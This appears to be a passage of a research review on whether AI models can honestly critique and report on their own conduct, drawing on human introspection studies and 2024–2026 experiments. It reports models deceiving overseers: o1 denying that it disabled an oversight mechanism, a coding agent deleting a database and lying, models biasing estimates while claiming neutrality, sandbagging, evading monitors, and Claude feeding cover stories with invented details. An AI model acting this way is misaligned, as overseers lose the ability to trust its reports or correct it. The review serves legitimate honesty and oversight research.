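Carlsmith thinks it quite likely that a model's goals will be "messy", a mix of habits and impulses with no single aim. Scheming may require more consistency than that. It also takes extra work, because the model has to keep checking whether it is safe to act on its real goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could leave the model less time for the task and lower its scores, although the effect might be small on complex tasks.

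This is a good reason not to assume that every false self-report from a current model is part of a long-term plan, but it is less reassuring about future models. Carlsmith expects long-term goals to be more likely in models trained on long tasks, such as earning money for a company over a year, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train such models.

A model without any lasting goal can also have a reason to corrupt its critique, such as protecting its score on a task where it cheated. Researchers can question models about their own conduct to test whether a separate reward for honesty removes that incentive. A human simulator needs no goal, so it can mislead people even if current models turn out to have nothing to hide.

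## The view from human self-criticism: a mind can misreport its own reasons

A critique can also be wrong when the critic has nothing to hide. People often give sincere, confident and false explanations of what they have just done, apparently because the part of the mind that explains has no access to the part that decided. On the third view of self-critique, models may fail in the same way. Rewarding candour would then achieve little, because a critic cannot disclose information it doesn't have.

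### Real causes and plausible ones

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the classic evidence that people can misreport their own reasons. Asked for their mother's maiden name, people answer at once but have no idea how the name came to mind. Yet they readily explain why they like a colleague or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those explanations come from.

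In one study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising related pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Most students still remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but these reports matched the actual effects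 poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

People also report influences that never occurred. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

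Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their choices but judge which causes are plausible, and are right when the real cause is a plausible one. A driver who says "I stopped because the light changed" is correct, but a passenger would have said the same. In several of the studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted the same false influences that participants reported. If participants had special access to their own minds, they should have done better than these observers. Researchers can apply the same test to AI by comparing a model's account of its own conduct with another model's account of that conduct.

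The studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and a student who gave their mother's use of Tide as the reason may have been partly right. Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found clear evidence that people did have access to them. People's accounts of their reasons are often unreliable, but introspection does not always fail.

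### Reasons for choices that people never made

The word-pair study could only compare groups. If 20 in 100 students say "Tide" after memorising the pairs and 10 in 100 say it without them, the pairs account for about 10 of the 20 answers, but nobody can tell which 10. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons.

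In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% including those they reported afterwards.

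Some participants justified the switched choice by citing a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews ruled out that participants had noticed the switch but been afraid to say so. If so, they were not hiding their real reasons but lacked access to them. A few explanations fit the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile.

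Better questioning may help people recover more of their reasons. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an expert guide participants through describing some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches, compared with about 20% for people without it. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware through specific mental acts.

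This is good evidence that people's access to their own reasons depends partly on how someone asks. But a person can detect that a face has been switched just by remembering the chosen one well, without knowing what caused the preference. A shopper who remembered every detail of a pair of stockings might still not know that its position had affected the choice.

### Judging one's own faults

A self-critic has to find faults as well as explain decisions, and people find faults more easily in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how susceptible they and the average American were to eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated themselves at 5.31 on average and the average American at 6.75. A second group rated themselves at 5.05 and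 their classmates at 5.85. But these students did not rate themselves as less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are hard to miss in oneself.

In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people overrate themselves. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that their ratings had been too favourable, while most insisted they were accurate. Some were presumably right, but if half of the 91 really were better than average, at least 33 of the 79 were not.

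Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes this blind spot partly to the weight people give to introspection. They look inward for signs of bias, but bias mostly works unconsciously, so finding none is weak evidence that they are unbiased. Similarly, a model that searched its chain of thought for an intention to mislead could wrongly conclude that it had none if it had never written the intention down.

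People judge their own reasoning more strictly when they think it is somebody else's. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people solved five logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another person. For one problem, the argument was their own, and the researchers falsely told them they had originally given a different answer.

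About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and the researchers excluded them. The others often rejected their own arguments, especially the bad ones.

| Share who rejected their own argument | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| All who missed the trick | 56% | 58% |
| Those whose answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Those whose answer was valid | 41% | 43% |

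In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer and then wrote an argument for it. Writing the argument did little to correct mistakes. Participants changed 17% of their invalid answers and 13% of their valid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same people were much better at telling good arguments from bad ones when they thought they were judging a stranger's.

This suggests that developers should keep a model from knowing that it wrote the work it is reviewing. But the participants also believed they had originally disagreed with the argument's conclusion. Trouche and colleagues think people relax their standards for any conclusion they agree with, whoever argued for it. A fresh copy of a model will probably agree with many of the original's conclusions, so hiding who wrote the work may not be enough.

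Another remedy is to give the critic a specific comparison to make. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had people with firm views on capital punishment read studies for and against its deterrent effect. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but they became less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result. Similarly, a model might review a plan better if told to consider how the plan would look if a rival had proposed it than if told to be honest.

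### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

People in the stocking and photograph studies had no reason to mislead anyone. But von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, liars often have to think hard, which can produce longer pauses and a higher-pitched voice. Someone who believes the falsehood has no such effort to give them away, and may also face a milder punishment if others discover the truth.

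In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) responds that the basic idea is sound but psychologists apply it too widely. A thermostat that reads too high is inaccurate, but it isn't deceiving itself. Self-deception requires a mind to hold two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one false, and the part with the accurate one must control what the other part learns. Many supposed examples, such as overconfidence, may involve only a single mistaken belief.

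Pinker also argues that self-deception is useful only when there is someone else to fool. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting. A mind that acts only on chances above 50% could attempt it if deluded into believing the chance is 70%. But it would do better to keep the accurate figure and lower its threshold to 30%, because a false belief can spoil other decisions. Someone who always dresses too warmly could adjust their thermometer to read five degrees high, but might then leave their plants outside to freeze.

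Other psychologists doubt that self-deception evolved for this purpose. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that it may have evolved because it directly benefits the individual. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral discomfort of deceiving people and whether others find a self-deceiver's claims credible. They also note that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they truly believe. Self-deception could instead be a by-product of how the mind works.

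The direct evidence is limited. Scientific American cites a 2012 finding by the psychologist Cameron Anderson that others see overconfident people as more competent and give them higher status. This shows that overconfidence can have social benefits, but not that an overconfident person also holds an accurate self-assessment elsewhere in the mind.

In another response to the theory, Harnad (2011) asks why unconscious robots would misinform themselves in order to misinform others. For Harnad, the real puzzle is what consciousness contributes. But Pinker's definition concerns only where information is stored and which part of the system can use it, so it could apply even to an unconscious machine.

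Suppose developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds signs of deliberate lying. Training might make the model more honest, or it might cut off the process that writes its reports from the accurate information. The second outcome is conjecture, but it would make a failure of access hard to distinguish from a failure of candour, because a motive to deceive would have produced a critic that sincerely reports a falsehood. The accurate information would still exist elsewhere in the model, where researchers might be able to find it.

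### How far the comparison holds

Some philosophers think that people learn their own thoughts in much the same way as they learn other people's. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), people interpret evidence in both cases, but have extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech. Similarly, a model that rereads its chain of thought has useful evidence about how it decided, but may still misinterpret it.

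Researchers can test a model's account in ways that they could never test a person's.

| Test | With a person | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the decision | The person remembers the first attempt | Each run can start from exactly the same text |
| Change one possible cause | Researchers usually compare different people | Researchers can compare runs of the same model |
| Present the work as a stranger's | About half of Trouche's participants noticed | A fresh copy has no memory of writing it |
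| Recover the original reasoning | Memories fade and change | Researchers can save the text and record the activations |
| Train on corrected reports | The true cause is seldom known | Researchers can measure some causes and reward accurate reports of them |

For example, researchers could ask a model to choose among four identical products 1,000 times, shuffling the order each time. If position had no effect, the model would choose the product on the far right about 250 times. If it did so 400 times, position would account for about 150 of those choices. The researchers could also turn off the randomness in the model's output, reorder the products in a single case, and see whether the choice changed. They could then train the model to report the influence of position correctly, which nobody could have done with the shoppers.

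This works best for causes that researchers can easily vary, such as an item's position. An intention to deceive is harder to isolate. If people instead grade the reports by how convincing they sound, training may teach the model to give plausible reasons. The human explanations in its training data supply many of these, including the mistaken reasons people give for their own choices.

The human studies may also lead us to underestimate how well models can detect their own deception. People have no reason to notice that an item's position on a table influences them. But a person who carefully works out a lie usually knows about it, and Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when a cause is both conspicuous and plausible. A model that has reasoned in words about how to mislead its supervisors should likewise be able to report the plan more easily than a habit it never put into words.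 The model that learned to describe loan applicants from some countries more harshly may be more like the shoppers, who did not report what had influenced them.

A model that misleads someone also need not have the kind of motive a person would. In 2026, researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, 400 blog posts and asked it to work out each writer's gender. It was wrong 29% of the time, often after fluent reasoning. The researchers then trained some versions of the model on its correct answers and others on its false ones, and tested them on unrelated questions, including some about subjects that China censors. The two kinds of training had nearly identical effects.

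The researchers then selected persuasive false answers that conflicted with what the model seemed to know. In 74% of these cases, a detector could recover the author's true gender from the model's activations. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more dishonest about censored subjects, but didn't change its results on a test of lying under pressure. The researchers suggest that a general disposition to deceive may also require a model to act on lasting private information and repeatedly succeed at concealing it. They tested only one kind of hidden knowledge, and other experiments have found that narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly.

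The same researchers observe that current models often overstate their work, seem embarrassed when someone points this out, and then do it again. A person caught doing this would be more likely to get defensive or invent a cover story. If such a model says it meant to deceive, it may be repeating a motive from human explanations of similar behaviour, and a denial could be just as uninformative.

If the third view is right, models should misreport their reasons even when they gain nothing from it, and should sometimes report influences that had no effect. Their mistakes should resemble the guesses of an outsider who has read the same text. That would distinguish the mistakes from a schemer's lies, but not from a human simulator's errors. Questions that help a model examine its evidence should reduce errors caused by poor access to its own reasons, but a larger reward for honesty should make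 little difference.

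## Do models know their own behaviour and reasons?

If models misreport their reasons as people often do, an outsider should be able to predict a model's behaviour about as well as the model can. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made this comparison using nine tests of behaviour, including discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. It covered twelve model entries from six developers, counting three of the most advanced models twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

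Each test measures how often a model does something in different situations. In the test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, the tester disputes the model's correct answers to questions on many academic subjects, and the model gives in more often in some subjects than in others. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the predictions are no guide to the behaviour.

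### Forecasts that fit any model

When given only a description of the situation, the models made almost useless predictions about themselves. Their predictions improved when they were shown the exact test questions, but not because of any special self-knowledge.

| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
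|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

AI assistants have a lot in common, so a model can predict some of its own behaviour just by knowing how assistants tend to behave. The +0.24 may reflect this general knowledge rather than self-knowledge. If a model also knew something about itself in particular, asking about itself should have produced better predictions than asking about AI agents in general. Instead, the general question did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Each model's answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

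Giving a model its own record from other parts of the test raised the correlation to +0.19. But a different model reading the same record reached +0.28, so the useful information was in the record.

The models might have had little to know about themselves if they all behaved alike. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour was peculiar to it. If r is the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the peculiar share is

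1 − (r / c)²

For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. This share was about 4% in a test of general capability but reached about 97% in tests of whether agents follow policies. In those agent tests, however, the models saw only the start of a long interaction, and anyone would find the rest hard to forecast.

Models did give more flattering answers when asked about themselves. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general, or 9 points below when they could see the exact questions. On one test of harmful choices, they denied almost all such behaviour in themselves but gave informative answers about other agents. Some of the failure may therefore be a lack of candour, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic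 misreporting. They advise developers not to be reassured when a model says "I would not".

Predicting future conduct is different from reporting a plan just made, though. A model's rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations does not appear in any one of its computations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why models struggle to report it, whereas a property of a single answer is present in the computation that produces it. A model might therefore be able to say that it has just deceived someone even if it has no idea how often it deceives people.

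### Evidence of more specific self-knowledge

Other experiments have found self-knowledge that is harder to explain by a model's general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model still predicted itself better. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to make risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples never named the trait.

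Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model in *Looking Inward* could have worked out its response to the hypothetical prompt and then described it. An outsider could not do this as well, but the model could do it without monitoring its own processing. Models also do not have this advantage over outsiders in every task. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

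Training can improve a model's self-knowledge, but it can also change the behaviour the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour and found that the models' self-reports partly described how they had behaved before the training.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that reports can keep up with such changes. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint to see whether it had affected the answer. They then trained the model to say how its answer would change without the hint, while also training it to keep answering as before.

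The model's answers changed anyway, so some of the explanations in its training data no longer described what it did. In those cases, its own explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figures were 82% in a similar test about moral judgements and 63% in one about refusing requests. A model that had only learned to imitate its training data would have described its old behaviour.

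Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of a Llama model's behaviour. Qwen then described its own behaviour better than Llama's, even though the two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of the questions. It described its own behaviour with 69% accuracy, compared with 88% when it trained on explanations of its own earlier behaviour. In another experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of them.

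Changes to the model's activations that altered its answers also tended to alter its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. This suggests the explanations drew on the same internal information as the answers. The correlation was only 0.53 in a version that had not been trained to keep its answers stable. That version also described its old behaviour better than its current behaviour.

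This is good evidence that models can learn to report what influenced a particular answer. But each model learned only one kind of task, and the influence was always a piece of text that researchers could delete, unlike an intention to deceive.

### Acting on information before being able to report it

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a stage at which a model could use information but not report it. They trained a larger Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as picking a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character gave different weights to features such as noise and price. The researchers chose these weights at random and never stated them, so the model had to learn them from examples of choices. They then asked the model for the weights in a separate conversation, where it could not see its earlier choices.

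| Point in training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reported weights with actual choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model's choices were already good, but its reports were poor. The reports then became much more accurate, even though the researchers never trained the model to report anything.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues think the model at first stored the weights in layers too late for its reporting process to use. In the models that reported accurately, the same layer mattered most for choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, the layer that mattered most for choosing came 11 layers after the one that mattered most for reporting. When the researchers trained only the earlier layers of a smaller model, its reports became more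 accurate, which supports this explanation.

They also compared the parts of a model that contributed to its choices with the parts that contributed to its reports. Across 32 pairs of models, the overlap was greater in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in those that didn't. A measure like this could eventually help developers judge whether a self-report is trustworthy without already knowing the truth. But all the accurate models came from the later point in training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier point, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between those stages.

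Similarly, a model could act consistently on a deceptive habit before its self-critique could report it.

### Noticing a planted thought

Researchers can also test whether a model notices changes to its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a Claude model's activations as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. The difference roughly represents the idea of capital letters. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, then added this difference to its activations. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. It did so before the injection could have shown up in its writing, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

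*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes similar results in open models. Google's Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and raised no false alarms under several versions of the question. Before any training as an assistant, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Experiments on another model suggest that the ability comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers.

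Disabling Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate for injected internal changes from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Detection probably rose because assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, a model with no hidden goal can still deny an internal change that it has access to. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), another model barely responded to injections until the prompt explained how it might detect them. It then identified 39.9% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

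A bias towards answering "yes" could explain some of these results more simply. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The increase was the same for these questions as for those about injected thoughts, with a correlation of 0.999. Lindsey had checked Claude for this bias and not found it.

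Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, so a bias towards answering "yes" could not raise its score. Training on this task raised a very small Llama model's average accuracy from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6%. Its accuracy at judging which of two injections was stronger, a task it had not trained on, rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

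Singh and colleagues tested whether models notice an injection into their activations or only that something is odd. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the models could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

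Models can also notice a disturbance without identifying its content. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) credits this distinction between noticing and identifying to earlier work by Lederman and Mahowald. Noticing may be little use against deception because a deceptive plan, unlike an injected thought, comes from the model's own ordinary processing and may not seem odd to it.

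### Making models describe their habits

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. To build one, Shenoy and colleagues first train hundreds of versions of a single model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour. For example, one version plays down safety problems, as a dishonest car mechanic might, and another adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling.

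They then train one adapter to work with all of these versions. They attach it to a version, ask that version a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, and adjust the adapter until the version describes its own behaviour. They don't change the weights that hold the implanted behaviour. The right answer differs between versions, so the adapter cannot succeed by learning a single reply. A further round of training favours accurate descriptions over plausible false ones. They then attach the adapter to models that were not used in its training.

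The main test used 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess. With the adapter attached, 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least once. A more practical measure is how often an AI investigator can use these descriptions to find the behaviour. The investigator had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

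The adapter also worked on the score-exploiting model that Dietz and colleagues had studied. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. But its answers never mentioned the goal behind all of them, which was to maximise its score, and the goal matters most for detecting scheming. The adapter may have learned to report individual behaviours but not the aims that connect them. An investigator might still work out the goal from the 16 reported behaviours.

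These successes are harder to explain by general knowledge of AI assistants, because that would not reveal which model plays down car safety. In a smaller Qwen model, a minimal adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests the model already had most of the information.

However, the adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, which had none of the implanted behaviours, the model often reported having behaviours from the adapter's training examples. Adding harmless role-play to those examples reduced correct reports of some harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it made the adapter less likely to report harm in general.

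False reports make an individual confession hard to interpret. Two of the test models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers contained a confession to sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that were not sandbagging. If one model in ten were sandbagging, a single confession would raise the probability that the model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. Combining many answers might help, but not if the same false confession keeps recurring.

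The adapter was also worse at revealing behaviours that were in the model before the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours both ways. When the researchers added the behaviours afterwards, 22% and 26% of answers revealed them, compared with only 8% and 10% when the behaviours were there from the start. Detection is therefore harder for a developer who wants to check a main model rather than a later modification of it.

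In August 2026, other researchers questioned how the adapter works. They took the activation pattern that Llama produces when it plays a role, such as a spy, and added it to models with implanted behaviours. Adding the spy pattern revealed those behaviours about as well as the adapter did, although the researchers had expected it to suppress them. They suggested that the adapter works partly by changing the character the model plays.

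If they are right, the models may still know their own behaviour, since the spy pattern contained no information about what the researchers had implanted. But a grader could mistake an example of a behaviour for a report of it. One model had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. Under the spy pattern, it described its conversations as a journey that comes "full circle", which could be either. The critics also found that misleading opening words could make a model with the adapter confess to almost anything, although the ordinary model had a similar weakness.

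### Influences that models deny

The adapters reveal general habits, but a self-critique also has to say what influenced a particular answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested this by asking models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate, but added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it was not. In other trials, the two causes changed places. The researchers set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side about half the time. If p is the share of estimates on that side, then

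bias = 2(p − 0.5)

About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped the good cause (a bias of about 0.8), compared with 58% of those from GPT-5.6 (a bias of 0.16).

In one example, the money went to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it lowering its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. As it did so, it said it would ignore the bet and give its "honest best estimate". Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause.

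No one can prove from a single estimate that the bet influenced it, so Betley and colleagues calculated how many estimates must have been biased. They assumed that as many of these as possible came from replies that admitted the bias, then from replies that at least mentioned the risk. For the Claude models, this left a large share of the biased estimates unaccounted for, so many replies that denied any influence must have been wrong.

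The user had hinted at the answer they wanted, so the models may have been trying to please the user rather than following their own values. In another version, the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly, so a wish to please may explain part of the effect. This matters little for self-critique, because a model that says the bet had no influence is wrong in either case.

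In a more realistic test, a user asked how likely the AI investment boom was to collapse and mentioned that they might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their own developer. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it affected the estimate. A critic reanalysed the data and found that the size of the effect varied about fivefold between three wordings of the question. Gemini also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic, so loyalty to a developer may not explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when the user's question merely quoted a tweet that tagged the company.

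The models that made false denials may not have known the truth, or they may have hidden it. Betley and colleagues say that a model which keeps revising its estimate in one direction either does not notice what it is doing or notices and is dishonest about it. We cannot tell which from the visible reasoning, because a sincere mistake and a deliberate lie would look the same there.

The cause is sometimes clearer when a user asks a model to choose at random between two leisure activities. Several models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred, even when they could have used a clock to randomise the choice. In some cases, a summary of the model's reasoning showed it choosing its favourite on purpose, so it had already put its real reason into words when it presented the choice to the user as random.

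## Do models admit deception when they are questioned?

A model that has put its real reason into words can still hide that reason from the people it works for. To test whether a model does this, researchers let it misbehave where they can see exactly what it does, then ask it about its behavior.

In 2024, Apollo Research questioned several models after they had misbehaved, including OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. After misconduct such as disabling an oversight mechanism, o1 kept denying what it had done in more than 85% of cases, while some other models usually admitted it. The researchers asked their questions in the same conversation as the misconduct, so ignorance probably doesn't explain o1's denials. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 news report of a similar case outside testing, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company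 database and then lied to the user about it.

The differences between models suggest that candour depends partly on how developers train them. If so, better training might improve it.

### Practice at admitting small mistakes

Li and colleagues call their method self-report fine-tuning. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 high-school-level factual questions, giving 770 examples. The assistant answers correctly in one conversation and falsely in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the initial answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

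They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a hidden objective. In one, it booked travel for conference visitors but had to choose only American Airlines flights, whatever the price. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it tutored a student while trying either to obtain the student's email address or to pass on a suspicious link. The model's instructions included the hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. For comparison, the model also did each task without a hidden objective.

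The ordinary GPT-4.1 denied having goals beyond helping the user every time the researchers asked. The trained version almost always admitted having them, and it falsely admitted this in no more than 1% of the runs without a hidden objective.

Li and colleagues combine these results in an F1 score. If p is the share of admissions that are true, and r is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits, then

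F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Training raised the model's average score from 0 to 0.98, where a perfect detector scores 1. But half the runs in this test had a hidden objective, far more than a developer would expect in practice. A model that admits 97% of its hidden objectives and makes false admissions in 1% of other runs would score about 0.98 on a test like this one. If only one run in 1,000 had a hidden objective, the same model would score about 0.16, because 91% of its admissions would be false.

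The researchers also tested whether questioning would reveal what the objective was. They split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the ordinary model revealed none. In a harder version, the instructions also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it was suspected. The cover story made no difference to how much the trained model revealed on three of the four tasks.

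The trained model was least forthcoming when the researchers asked whether its behaviour could cause harm. This may be partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to themselves.

After self-report training, the model completed its hidden objectives and evaded a separate monitor about as often as before.

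### Why the model has to make the mistakes itself

Perhaps surprisingly, training a model to admit errors about school subjects can also make it admit to sabotage. Sam Marks has argued that honesty training works only where a model would otherwise have lied. Marks reported that nearly all the benefit disappeared if the model had not first learned to give false answers. Li and colleagues, who compared several kinds of training, later published slightly less stark results.

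| What the model practised | Honesty about hidden objectives |
|---|---|
| Giving false answers, then admitting them | High, with some details revealed on every task |
| Admitting false answers that the researchers supplied | Much lower on two of four tasks, with no details revealed on any |
| The same, with an instruction to give false answers | Partly restored |
| Calling its own mistakes false, although it believed them | Mostly lost |
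| Calling its own mistakes true, because it believed them | Largely restored |

Before Li and colleagues trained it, GPT-4.1 was right 99% of the time when it said whether an answer was true, so there was almost no dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give false answers made it less honest about them, and its accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that teaching it to admit the false answers then required a larger change to the model, and that this change carried over to other situations.

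Another experiment tested whether the model was learning to be honest or only to be correct. It used very hard questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, so the model evidently believed that answer. When the model was trained to call the answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, most of the benefit disappeared. Training it to call the answer true instead brought most of the benefit back.

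In both versions, the model practised saying that one answer was true and another was false, so a general tendency to confess cannot explain the difference between them. This is good evidence that the model had learned to state what it believed, and that it applied this habit to hidden objectives as well as school questions.

### An easy secret to tell

The model in these experiments could reread its hidden objective in its instructions, which makes the experiments a good test of candour but also makes confession easy. Li and colleagues counted a confession as correct whenever they had given the model a hidden objective, even if it had failed to carry the objective out (it succeeded in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task). A model could therefore score well by repeating its instructions, without examining anything it had done.

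The researchers gave the model no reason for secrecy except an order. Confessing therefore meant disobeying, and training had made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's practice at giving false answers. They think the drop probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

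They also accept that a model might hide an objective more carefully if it had acquired it in training. The model might not even be able to put such an objective into words, in which case honest answers would not reveal it.

Some models are more candid than others even without special training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details on these tasks, while GPT-4.1 revealed none. When the researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply for it, using words such as "My secret objective is", it revealed everything. But if the instructions included a cover story, Claude mentioned it in almost every interrogation, and the researchers recovered 40% to 48% less on three of the four tasks. Claude often began with the cover story, added invented details, and told the truth only in answer to the last question.

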